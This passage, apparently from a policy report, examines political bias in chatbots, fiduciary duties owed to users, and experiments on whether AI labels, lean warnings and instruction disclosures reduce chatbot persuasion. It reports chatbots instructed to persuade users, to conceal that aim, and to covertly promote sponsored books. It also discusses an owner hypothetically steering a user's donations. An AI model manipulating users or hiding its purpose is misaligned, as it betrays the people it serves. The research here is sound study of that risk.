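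People may also call chatbots unbiased because they are comparing chatbots with the people around them. Hobbs and colleagues surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about asking chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Some LGBTQ+ participants thought chatbots might be less biased against them than the people they knew offline. For someone with hostile relatives, that could easily be correct, but a person can believe it and still think the chatbot has biases of its own. LGBTQ+ participants were also less likely than the others to have used chatbots for such advice. The sample was small, and the study wasn't about party politics.

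### Is politics ending the belief in neutral chatbots?

American politicians now tell voters that chatbots take sides. In a speech at Samford University in Alabama on December 1, 2026, Vice President JD Vance said that the creators of nearly every powerful model are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". He warned that without accountability they would "embed their worldview into every search, every chat". He noted "the possible exception of Elon Musk". Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) quotes the passage at length.

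As an example, Vance said that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. According to Semblen's comparison of the coverage, *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, news outlets repeated this claim without further detail, so it is hard to assess. Vance also wanted Congress to pass free-speech protections for the age of AI, and predicted that without them the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship in American history.

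Four days later, Molloy (2026) replied in The New Republic with *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, pointing out that Vance had made an exception for Musk, "the one guy who's been caught doing it". In 2025 Senator Markey's office had published letters with a similar complaint that Republicans stayed silent after Grok wrote that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right". A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, but xAI's published system prompts are good evidence for Molloy's point about Musk.

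Vance is right that the leading chatbots lean left in most tests. His claim that this comes from the politics of the people who build them is weaker, because Grok has often leaned left too.

It is too early to say whether such disputes are changing what users believe, because nobody seems to have asked the same question about neutrality repeatedly over several years. American voters expressed their distrust in June, before Vance's speech. In Britain, people further to the right were slightly more likely than others to trust chatbots on elections, whereas one would expect them to be less likely to if complaints about progressive chatbots had spread there.

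If people stopped believing that chatbots are neutral, they might read ChatGPT as earlier readers read a party paper. That would weaken the objection that users are off their guard. But "they are all progressive" is a much cruder warning than the party name on a newspaper, and someone who believes it may reject accurate answers along with slanted ones. Vance's exception for Musk could also lead his supporters to treat Grok as the neutral chatbot. They would then trust a different company without being any more careful.

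### Can an assistant serve two masters?

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall writes that political bias in AI differs from bias in earlier media for three reasons: people treat AI as an adviser instead of a broadcaster, they can't easily see how it constructs its answers, and it increasingly acts on their behalf. The second difference is one of degree, since newspapers were secretive too, but advising people and acting for them are different roles from broadcasting.

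*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported in October that just 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about the midterms. Most of these users wanted to know about candidates or issues. Chatbot use was therefore far from what the businessman Mark Cuban predicts, in a remark Hall quotes, which is that every voter will ask ChatGPT whom to vote for and why.

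People consult chatbots about many parts of their lives. In the survey by Enock and Margetts, 31% of weekly users asked at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, such as help with an important decision, and a quarter used them for deep conversations on subjects such as religion, morality or politics.

Critics of partisan chatbots object that an adviser has obligations to the person who asks. A newspaper speaks to the public, and no reader expects it to put his or her interests first. An assistant answers one person, who often shares private details and expects help with their own purpose. If the owner also wants to promote a party, the assistant has to serve both the owner and the user, whose aims may conflict.

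The conflict is greater when the assistant acts for the user. If a user asks it to choose a charity for flood victims and donate £50, a partisan owner could have it favour charities allied with the owner's side, even if others would help more people. A party newspaper could urge readers to give to a cause, but it couldn't spend their money.

A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, whom the law requires to act in the interests of a person who depends on them. Before modern chatbots existed, the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies are in a similar position, because their users give them sensitive information, depend on their services and can't see how they operate. He concluded that these companies should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor's.

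Balkin also argued that American free-speech law gives the government more room to regulate what fiduciaries do with their clients' information than what speakers tell the public. If this principle applied to an openly partisan chatbot, its owner would remain free to have it argue for tighter immigration rules. But if a user confided that he was afraid of losing his job, and the chatbot used this fear to win him over, the owner would be exploiting information given in trust.

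Two other legal scholars, Lina Khan and David Pozen, criticised the theory in 2019, pointing out that a company's directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with users'. A company that earns advertising money from a neutral assistant also has divided loyalties, so politics is only one source of the problem.

### What do the companies say the assistant's role is?

Anthropic and OpenAI both reject a partisan role for their assistants, at least by default. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that sets out how Claude should behave and that it uses in training. The constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people on all sides. By default, Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. This applies mainly where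 informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

Business customers that build products on Claude may adjust this default. A conservative magazine could, in principle, offer its readers a version of Claude that argues the magazine's case. But Anthropic doesn't let these customers make Claude work against its users or manipulate them against their own interests. In effect, the constitution permits one-sided argument but not disloyalty to the user, which is close to Balkin's distinction.

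OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or leaving out viewpoints. OpenAI lets developers customise its models within limits, and in practice they can make a model take sides, as the two partisan fact-checkers based on GPT-5.1 show.

These documents describe what the companies want, which may differ from what users get, as the Washington Post's test showed. Hall also objects that both companies used their own models as judges in their studies of bias. His team found that models' ratings of bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans. He wants companies to rely on users and independent organisations instead.

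The promises also affect what users can fairly expect. A company that compares its assistant to a civil servant asks users for the trust they give to civil servants, and it wrongs those users if the assistant secretly favours a party. Gab makes no such promise about Arya's politics. Users of an openly partisan chatbot have less reason to complain when it argues for its side, though they can still complain if it misleads them about facts or mishandles a task.

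### People already take advice from partisans

Defenders of partisan chatbots can reply that people often knowingly consult committed advisers. A voter asks a party worker how to register, a worshipper asks a priest about a failing marriage, and a tenant takes an eviction case to a lawyer who campaigns for tenants' rights. Some choose such an adviser because of the commitment. The tenant may reasonably think a lawyer who cares about the cause will work harder.

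This reply shows that an adviser doesn't have to be neutral. But some of these advisers have duties that a chatbot's owner lacks. An American lawyer whose own commitments might seriously limit their work for a client must generally get the client's informed consent, and a lawyer who betrays a client can be disbarred. A priest or party worker has no such legal code, but usually knows the person asking and has a reputation to protect.

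An adviser who is open about supporting a cause can still have divided loyalties. In *Serving Two Masters* (1976), the law professor Derrick Bell described civil rights lawyers who kept demanding racially integrated schools while many of the Black parents they represented had come to care more about the quality of teaching. Everyone knew what cause the lawyers supported, but the lawyers controlled the cases, and the parents had few other lawyers to turn to.

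Users of a partisan chatbot can switch more easily than those parents could, but they may not know when its politics affect its answers. People consult a priest on a fairly narrow range of questions and know roughly where his faith will affect what he says, whereas they ask one chatbot about spreadsheets, rashes and rent. Someone who chose a conservative chatbot for its views on religion may not expect those views to influence its advice on a dispute with a landlord.

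### A question about abortion law

Suppose a pregnant woman in an American state asks an openly anti-abortion chatbot whether she can legally have an abortion. She needs to know the time limit, any exceptions and whether she could travel to another state. The chatbot could tell her all this accurately and add that it believes abortion is wrong. A candid priest would give her much the same advice, and the chatbot's owner does not seem to have wronged her.

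The chatbot could also fail her by leaving out an exception that applies to her, even if every sentence in its answer were true. A chatbot that supports abortion rights could fail another user by not mentioning the help available if she continued her pregnancy. Knowing which side the chatbot is on might prompt either woman to check elsewhere, but she still wouldn't know what was missing. A legal deadline also leaves little time for a rival source to correct the answer.

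Human advisers raise the same problem. Opponents of abortion run pregnancy centres across the United States, and critics accuse some of hiding their purpose from the women who visit. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court found that California had probably violated the free speech of licensed centres by requiring them to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. American law gives advisers who take a side considerable freedom on this subject, but critics can still blame a centre that misleads someone who came for help.

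A declared viewpoint is much easier to defend if the woman asks whether abortion is wrong, because she has asked for a moral judgment and chosen whose to hear. Anthropic's constitution lists the ethics of abortion as an example of a question on which Claude should withhold its opinion. In the study by Stray and colleagues, conservatives' ratings of balanced answers on abortion suggested that some people would prefer an adviser that gives one.

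### A request for the news

When someone asks an openly socialist chatbot what happened today, it has to decide which stories matter, as an editor does, and its politics will affect the choice. The comparison with a party newspaper works best for this kind of request, because a user who knows the chatbot is socialist can expect it to put a strike near the top, and can ask a conservative one for a different selection.

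Users still can't see which stories the chatbot left out, just as Republican readers couldn't in 1872. Some users are already sceptical about errors. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. But a reader who spots a wrong date may not notice that the chatbot left out a whole scandal.

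A request to summarise a particular article is different. Suppose the article says a tax cut would leave poor families better off but greatly increase the government's debt, and a conservative chatbot's summary mentions only the benefit to families. The user gets a wrong idea of the article and would have to read it to find out, which is the work they wanted to avoid. The chatbot's declared politics do not excuse the omission. A blind voter who asks a party worker to read out the ballot still expects to hear every name, though the worker may then recommend a candidate.

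## Does telling users about a chatbot's lean protect them?

Disclosure can protect users, but how much depends on what they are told. In the most direct experiment so far, showing people a chatbot's instructions to persuade them halved its effect on their opinions, while telling them only that it was an AI made almost no difference. A warning that a chatbot favours the other party also makes people harder to persuade. Nobody has tested the effect of telling people that a chatbot favours their own party, although a party's supporters are the most likely users of a chatbot that openly favours it.

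Three kinds of disclosure are easy to confuse:

- Identity disclosure tells users that they are talking to an AI.
- Lean disclosure tells them which political side the chatbot favours.
- Intent disclosure tells them what the owner has instructed the chatbot to persuade them of, and how.

The owner of an openly partisan chatbot discloses its lean by definition, but may not disclose the intent behind it. For example, an owner could announce that a chatbot is socialist without mentioning an instruction to argue for a rent freeze whenever a user asks about housing.

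### Does it help to know that the speaker is an AI?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling readers who wrote an argument changes how much it persuades them. The researchers asked 1,601 Americans to read a short text about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all the texts. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing.

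The texts moved readers' support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Readers who saw the AI label moved almost exactly as much as those who saw no label, and about one point less than those who saw the human label, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Older readers, however, moved about three points less with the AI label than with the human one. The labels had no significant effect on how accurate readers thought the text was or whether they would share it.

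The label failed even though it gave many readers new information. Among readers who saw no label, only 31% thought an AI had written the text, and 39% thought a human had. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. In *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, Hedrih (2026) suggests that the texts may have avoided the usual suspicion of AI because they were deliberately written to be factual and logical.

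A label identifying a chatbot as AI adds even less when people are talking to it directly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Some saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation, and others saw none. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% later said they had seen one.

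The AI label did not reduce persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, a limit they had set before collecting the data. They ran the experiment a few days before the European Union began requiring chatbot companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, and modelled their label on the EU's design. Such a notice may still matter where people could mistake a chatbot for a human, but it gives users little protection against the chatbot's arguments.

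### What happens when people see the instructions?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label with an intent disclosure added, which began, "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The disclosure then named the policy the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions. Participants also read that the chatbot would use facts, evidence and expert opinions, and that it had orders not to admit it was trying to persuade them. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a shorter warning remained above and below the chat.

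| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points out of 100 | Participants who typed a phrase of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 | 7.5% |
| AI label with the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 | 15.5% |

The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), after adjusting for people's starting opinions. The estimated effect was a reduction on all 60 policies. About a fifth of the group did not remember the disclosure correctly afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among people who took it in.

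People who saw the instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no label. They also looked harder for flaws in the arguments and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier. They thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties against it. Owners who honestly disclose their intent are therefore judged more harshly, which gives owners a reason to reveal as little as they can.

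The chatbot still moved people by 6.3 points after telling them nearly everything about its purpose, so even that much disclosure gave only partial protection. An openly partisan chatbot might also get a milder reaction. This one revealed that it had orders to hide its goal, which is alarming in itself, and an owner who is open about a chatbot's politics has no need to give such orders. The experiment can't separate the effect of that revelation from that of the rest of the disclosure.

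The setting could also have made the protection look larger or smaller than it would be in ordinary use. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately chose policies on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive. Participants had to read the page and complete at least two rounds of conversation. Outside an experiment, some people would skip the warning, and others would read it and close the chat, which would protect them completely.

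### What if people learn only which side it favours?

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, come closest to testing the effect of telling users about a chatbot's lean. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs about the economy that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that each job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer job for citizens. Each person discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

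Before the conversation, the researchers randomly gave people one of four introductions:

- One group saw a blank waiting screen.
- Another read a general notice that companies try to reduce bias but that "no system can be perfectly neutral on all topics".
- The third read a paragraph warning that ChatGPT's training text might tilt its answers against their own party.
- The last group read a similar warning that also described political donations or statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a photograph of him beside a politician from the other party.

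Among people who saw a blank screen instead of a warning, ChatGPT reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The reduction was 0.93 points after the shorter party warning and 0.86 after the longer one, so the longer warning cut persuasion by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%). The longer warning also lowered the share of people who ended up either rejecting the belief entirely or choosing the economists' statement instead, from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1%.

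The general notice had no detectable effect. People apparently need to know which way a chatbot leans before they treat it differently, so an owner who admits only that every AI has biases helps them very little.

People who read the longer warning wrote more and argued more, although DiGiuseppe and Robison had thought the party warnings might lead people to ignore the chatbot. The warnings worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, even though more Republicans already believed that ChatGPT was biased against them.

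Republicans read a warning that the chatbot's training text included a lot of left-leaning material, while Democrats read that the same chatbot's training text included a lot of right-leaning material. The researchers used real facts about Altman and told everyone afterwards that the evidence on ChatGPT's lean was inconclusive. The experiment therefore measures what happens when people believe a chatbot opposes their party, whether or not it does. A politician who calls a chatbot biased could have the same effect as an accurate disclosure by its owner.

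People in He and colleagues' fact-checking experiments received hints about a chatbot's politics instead of a warning. They saw examples of its sources and coloured badges in its answers, blue for left-leaning outlets and red for right-leaning ones. Yet a chatbot that leaned towards the other side was nearly as effective as one that leaned towards their own.

This seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's result, but the two tasks were different. A blue badge describes a source, whereas people given the party warnings were told that the chatbot might be biased against them. The fact-checkers were also judging particular headlines, often with help from sites such as Snopes, while ChatGPT was arguing against beliefs about the economy. Moreover, everyone in the fact-checking experiments saw the hints, so the results can't show whether the hints weakened the chatbots' influence.

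### What does a warning cost when the chatbot is right?

The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment told people what most economists believe. With the longer warning, about 12 fewer out of every 100 people with a mistaken belief completely changed their minds. Some of the six questions are more open to dispute than others, but if the economists are right, the warning's main effect was to keep some people from correcting a mistake.

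A simple calculation shows when this cost outweighs the benefit. Let s be the average distance that a chatbot moves people's beliefs, q the share of these movements that are towards the truth, and d the fraction by which a disclosure reduces persuasion. Without a disclosure, the net movement towards the truth is

qs − (1 − q)s = s(2q − 1).

With a disclosure, it is

(1 − d) × s(2q − 1).

Disclosing a chatbot's lean reduces the damage from one that is wrong more than half the time, but if the chatbot is right more than half the time, people learn less from it because of the disclosure.

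The chatbots in He and colleagues' study were usually right. The left-leaning one judged 88–91% of headlines correctly, depending on the experiment and on whether the headlines were true, and the right-leaning one 80–91%. If a chatbot is right 85% of the time and moves trust by one point whether it is right or wrong, the net gain is 0.70 points. A disclosure that cut persuasion by 28% would lower that gain to 0.50. For a chatbot that is right only 30% of the time, the same disclosure would reduce a net loss of 0.40 points to 0.29.

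The calculation assumes that people discount true and false claims equally. A better disclosure would make them check more carefully, so that false claims lost more of their persuasive effect than true ones. Both research teams observed extra arguing, which might have this effect, but neither compared accurate persuasion with inaccurate persuasion. He et al. found that people's trust in false headlines rose when a chatbot wrongly called them true, by 0.45 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.27 in the other.

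People who read the longer party warning also became less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again, and slightly less inclined to trust chatbots in general. If a disclosure by one partisan chatbot had the same effect, people might stop listening to more balanced ones too.

Those who favour disclosure can reply that people have a right to know who is trying to influence them, even if they learn less as a result. This is a strong argument for telling users about a real lean, but a weaker one for attaching alarming warnings to chatbots that are usually accurate. The calculation also doesn't apply to pure disputes over values, such as whether abortion is wrong, where there is no agreed truth to move towards.

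### Are chatbots with a stated party harmless?

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim and colleagues had 1,983 Americans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot, varying the chatbot's stated party and whether it agreed with the user. People's feelings about the two parties changed, but there was no sign that the conversations made their own positions more extreme or more moderate. This might suggest that telling people a chatbot's party protects them.

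This is weak evidence of safety, mainly because the researchers did not build the chatbots to persuade. They wanted to separate a speaker's party from the speaker's opinion, so they assigned each chatbot a party and an opinion and had it keep the discussion civil. In the experiments where chatbots changed minds, researchers had told the chatbots to persuade people, often by giving as much evidence as possible. The owner of a partisan chatbot could give it the same instruction.

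Everyone in Kim and colleagues' experiment had a political conversation with a chatbot that stated its party. The researchers compared these conversations with one another, so they couldn't detect an effect common to all of them. No group talked to the same chatbots without learning their party, so the experiment can't show that the party label protected anyone. Some participants also misread which side of the issue their chatbot had taken, which made the differences between groups smaller.

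### Does it help to notice the bias yourself?

People sometimes argue that disclosure is pointless because biased chatbots influence even those who notice the bias. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* reported that, in one experiment, people who spotted a chatbot's bias were "just as influenced" as those who didn't.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans use a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, and found that the biased ones shifted participants' opinions and budget choices. They didn't tell anyone in advance that a chatbot might be biased, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would have protected users. After both tasks, they asked participants whether their chatbot had been biased, and 54% of those who had used a biased one answered "likely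 yes" or "definitely yes".

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a chatbot but couldn't control who noticed its bias. Some people might have noticed because the chatbot pushed them harder, and the harder push might also have changed their minds more, which would hide any protection that noticing gave. The researchers acknowledge that comparing people who noticed with those who didn't can't establish cause and effect.

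The groups were also small. About 100 participants in biased conditions noticed the bias, or roughly 25 for each combination of party and biased chatbot. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between these participants and the others, but they say the study may have had too few people to detect one. They found some signs that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were less affected, but that knowledge wasn't randomly assigned either.

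Two experiments, one by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and one by DiGiuseppe and Robison, provide better evidence because both teams randomly decided what to tell people. Knowing about a chatbot's bias or purpose reduces its influence, but much of that influence remains.

### Can disclosure make things worse?

Research on human advisers shows that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high.

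Advisers who stood to gain from high estimates gave even higher advice when they had to disclose that interest. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration. Their estimates were worse than those of people who had not been told about the conflict, and the advisers earned more. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the expected discount, or may feel entitled to exaggerate once the other person has had fair warning.

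Owners of chatbots could react the same way. After announcing that a chatbot is conservative, an owner might see less need to have it mention the other side, or might make it argue harder to overcome users' doubts. The chatbot experiments couldn't detect this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately gave their chatbot no information about what users had seen, and DiGiuseppe and Robison gave ChatGPT the same instructions for every group. Their results show how users react to a warning when the chatbot's instructions don't change in response to it.

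Loewenstein and Cain later worked with Sunita Sah on another way disclosure can fail. People sometimes follow advice they distrust because refusing it would look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. This pressure is probably weaker with a chatbot, since a user can ignore its advice without facing anybody.

The closest evidence about conflicts of interest in chatbots comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose one to keep. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

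| How people searched for a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The warning and labels had little effect, though they didn't backfire. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could have been due to chance. The chatbot lost far more influence when it had to hide its purpose than when its purpose was disclosed, probably because it couldn't promote the books as forcefully while hiding it.

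Even people who saw the labels often failed to connect them with what the chatbot was doing. Salvi and colleagues scored participants on how well they could identify the promoted books, giving zero to anyone who noticed no bias. The labelled group averaged 35.1%. The researchers then explained the promotion and let everyone exchange their book for a dollar. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the labelled group, as it did in the two groups whose chatbots tried to persuade them without a warning.

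It is unclear why this disclosure did so much less than the one in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. People had little to lose by choosing a sponsored book, since it could well be good, and few probably had an opinion about it beforehand. The warning was also less detailed than a full set of instructions. A disclosure about politics might work better because people have opinions to defend.

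### What about users who agree with the chatbot?

The most important gap in this research is how disclosure affects people who share the chatbot's lean. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people only about a lean against their own party. A conservative who learns that a chatbot is conservative may take this as a reason to trust it.

Some evidence suggests that announcing a chatbot's lean could make it more persuasive to users who share that lean. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites research in which people put more trust in AI agents whose values seemed close to their own. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people were most satisfied with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. When He and colleagues let people choose a fact-checker, most liberals and conservatives picked the one on their own side. None of these findings shows that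 the announcement itself makes a chatbot more persuasive, but the possibility is hard to dismiss.

Even a small increase in trust among sympathisers could cancel the protection that other users get. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate of a partisan chatbot's reach, that 20% of its users disagree with it and 80% agree. Suppose also that it would persuade both groups equally without a disclosure, and that a disclosure cuts persuasion by 28% among those who disagree. If it raises persuasion by a fraction x among those who agree, the average change is

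0.20 × (−0.28) + 0.80 × x.

This is zero when x is 0.07, so a disclosure that made sympathisers just 7% easier to persuade would leave the chatbot's average influence unchanged.

Assuming that a chatbot persuades sympathisers as much as other users may exaggerate the danger, since sympathisers already agree with much of what it says. But a user can share a chatbot's general politics without having an opinion on every subject. Someone who chose it for its views on religion might accept its claims about a local tax without checking them. A sympathiser might also believe a false story about the other party more readily because it came from a trusted source.

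Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results leave the question open. They report no evidence that people's initial support for a policy changed how intent disclosure affected anger and arguing back, the only outcomes they checked for this. They didn't report a test of whether disclosure reduced persuasion equally among supporters and opponents. Other researchers could run one with their published data, but even then, supporting one policy is different from sharing a chatbot's declared politics.

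A direct test would give people the same arguments from the same chatbot and randomly tell them that it favours their party, that it favours the other party, or nothing about its lean. Some of the arguments would need to contain false claims, to show whether people check less when they believe the chatbot favours their party.

### Would a short label work, and for how long?

Owners are more likely to write "conservative" beside a chatbot's name than to show users a page of instructions. Nobody has compared the two. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, adding Altman's politics and photograph to the party warning made little difference, while the general notice that left out the direction of bias had no effect. If naming the direction is what protects users, a one-word label could provide much of that protection. But even their shorter warning was a full paragraph, which explained where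 the bias might come from and told people to watch for it. A one-word label does neither, and it doesn't show users which opinion the chatbot is trying to change.

Repetition might also weaken a disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr name this as a limitation of their study, because people saw the warning for the first time and talked to the chatbot immediately afterwards. Someone who uses a partisan chatbot every day may stop noticing its label, as many people click past cookie notices without reading them. Even users who know the label well might not think of it when they ask about something that doesn't seem political.

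Familiarity could instead make users more careful, because over several months they might learn which subjects get politically slanted answers and check those answers elsewhere. The history of partisan media supports both possibilities. Readers of party newspapers seem to have discounted what they read, but the effect of Fox News didn't shrink as viewers got to know the channel. Researchers could test this by repeating the eight-week study of covert persuasion with a chatbot that tells a random half of its users about its lean.

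## What would an adequate disclosure contain, and does any rule require it?

An adequate disclosure would tell users who owns a chatbot, which side it takes on which subjects, and what its owner has instructed it to argue. Neither US federal law nor EU law requires owners to tell the public all of this. The main EU disclosure rule for chatbots requires only that users be told they are talking to an AI. In experiments, telling people this made almost no difference to how much they were persuaded.

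### What would users need to know?

A one-word label such as "conservative" leaves out most of what a careful user would want to check. Six items would cover the main ways an owner can steer a chatbot.

| Item | What it tells a user | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and main funders | Whose interests the chatbot may serve | Look at company registers and accounts |
| Declared viewpoint | Which way to expect its arguments to lean | Compare it with the answers |
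| Measured lean by topic | Where the answers match the declared viewpoint | Repeat the published test |
| Relevant instructions | What it will argue for, and what it will leave out | Run the published instructions on the same model and compare the answers |
| Favoured sources | Where its facts come from | Count the sources it cites |
| Dated record of changes | Whether it is still the chatbot they chose | Put old questions to it again |

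A chatbot may favour its owner on subjects that its declared viewpoint doesn't mention, so users need to know who owns the chatbot as well as what its politics are. An owner who adapts another company's model should also name that model, because the model's lean may carry over, as seems to have happened with Truth Search.

An adequate disclosure should include the instructions that affect political answers. Owners have good reasons to keep some other instructions private, such as rules that stop people from extracting dangerous information. If the owner has also fine-tuned the model, publishing the system prompt isn't enough, and the disclosure should include the guidelines that raters follow on political questions.

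Fisher and colleagues recommend disclosing a similar set of information: the results of political bias tests, the system prompt and the likely sources of bias. They want owners to display it prominently, as a description of the model's perspective rather than a grade.

### A sample notice

Suppose that a company called Orchard Civic runs an openly partisan chatbot named Orchard. Before the first conversation, users could see this notice:

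> Orchard is an AI chatbot with political views. Orchard Civic Ltd owns it, and the Hallam family trust provides a third of the funding. Orchard supports traditional social values and strong trade unions. It usually argues the right's case on abortion and immigration, and the left's case on wages and the environment. We have told it to argue against higher rail fares whenever you ask about travel. It gives opposing arguments only if you ask for them. It searches the Northern Ledger and the Parish Review before other sites. We last changed its instructions on 3 November 2026. The full instructions, every earlier version and our test results are on our website.

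Most people could read this in about half a minute. The third paragraph contains the intent disclosure. Someone planning a weekend trip may not remember it, so Orchard should repeat the line about rail fares when it mentions them.

An owner could also lie in such a notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the owner reports, and they argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

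### The political nutrition label

Fisher and colleagues propose a standard format for reporting a model's measured political lean. They call it a Political Nutrition Label, after the panels on packaged food. It would show the model's position on several scales, such as economic policy, social policy and attitudes to the establishment. It could also describe the training text and the people who developed and tested the model. Their mock label, for an imaginary model in the United States, shows a liberal lean on some measures and lets users select another country or language.

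The first difficulty is who would do the measuring. Companies have the money and the data, but they would be assessing their own products. A government could make labels compulsory, as the American food regulator does for nutrition, but Fisher and colleagues warn that a ruling party could then require the label to show how strongly each model supports the current leader. Independent groups, such as Reporters Without Borders, which monitors press freedom, are further from political control, but they have little money and usually can't compel a company to cooperate.

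It is also unclear which test a label should use. Tests of a chatbot's politics can conflict, whereas two laboratories measuring the sugar in a biscuit should get nearly the same answer. Brookings found Arya the most conservative of seven chatbots, but the Washington Post found that half of Arya's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. Whoever chose the test would decide which result appeared on the label, and Fisher and colleagues accept that this choice is political.

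A result for one country may mislead users in another. GPT-5.5's support for a single-payer health system counts as left-leaning in the United States, but in Britain the Conservatives also support a tax-funded health service. Fisher and colleagues therefore want separate labels for different countries and languages. A chatbot available worldwide would need dozens of labels, and small countries would probably get theirs last.

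Publishing the questions and the full answers would ease all these problems, because anyone who distrusted the official score could calculate another. A journalist used Convovo's published data to show that headlines about Grok's voting advice had left out the refusals. But few users would check the data themselves. Fisher and colleagues add that a label about politics could distract people from whether a model is safe and useful.

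### How can one score hide strong views?

Suppose that a tester scores Orchard's answers from −1 (only the left's arguments) to +1 (only the right's), and that it averages −0.7 on wages, −0.7 on the environment, +0.6 on immigration and +0.8 on abortion. Its overall score is

(−0.7 − 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.

A label with a single left-right score would place Orchard exactly in the centre, although it takes a side on every subject.

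Real models can look moderate for the same reason. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models by telling each one to pretend to be a member of Congress voting on bills, a Supreme Court justice deciding 59 cases, and a voter answering 46 survey questions. It compared their answers with those of real legislators, justices and voters.

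The model Mistral Nemo gave strongly liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion, and strongly conservative ones on gun control and the police. Other models mixed their views differently, with DeepSeek at its most conservative on government spending and Grok on climate. OpenAI's GPT-4o came closest to being consistently partisan. On almost every issue, its answers were near those of strong Democrats or to the left of them.

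The result also depended on the comparison group. Compared with members of Congress, the models fell between the two parties on the main partisan scale. On a second scale, which political scientists usually associate with civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86% of Democrats in Congress. Most models fell between the liberal and conservative justices, but compared with ordinary voters they were closest to strong Democrats. A label that calls a model "moderate" therefore needs to name the comparison group.

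The study gives weaker evidence that the models' views were extreme. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, and used the variance of a model's answers as a measure of inconsistency. If p is the share of conservative answers, the average is 2p − 1 and the variance is

1 − (2p − 1)².

A model that splits its answers evenly has a variance of 1, and a model that gives 90% conservative answers has a variance of 0.36. The variance depends only on the share of answers on each side, so a model with mild preferences can score the same as one with strong preferences. The results by topic are more informative, but each is based on an average of only about six questions. A model can appear more conservative than strong Republicans on guns just by giving the conservative answer every time, which the average strong Republican doesn't do.

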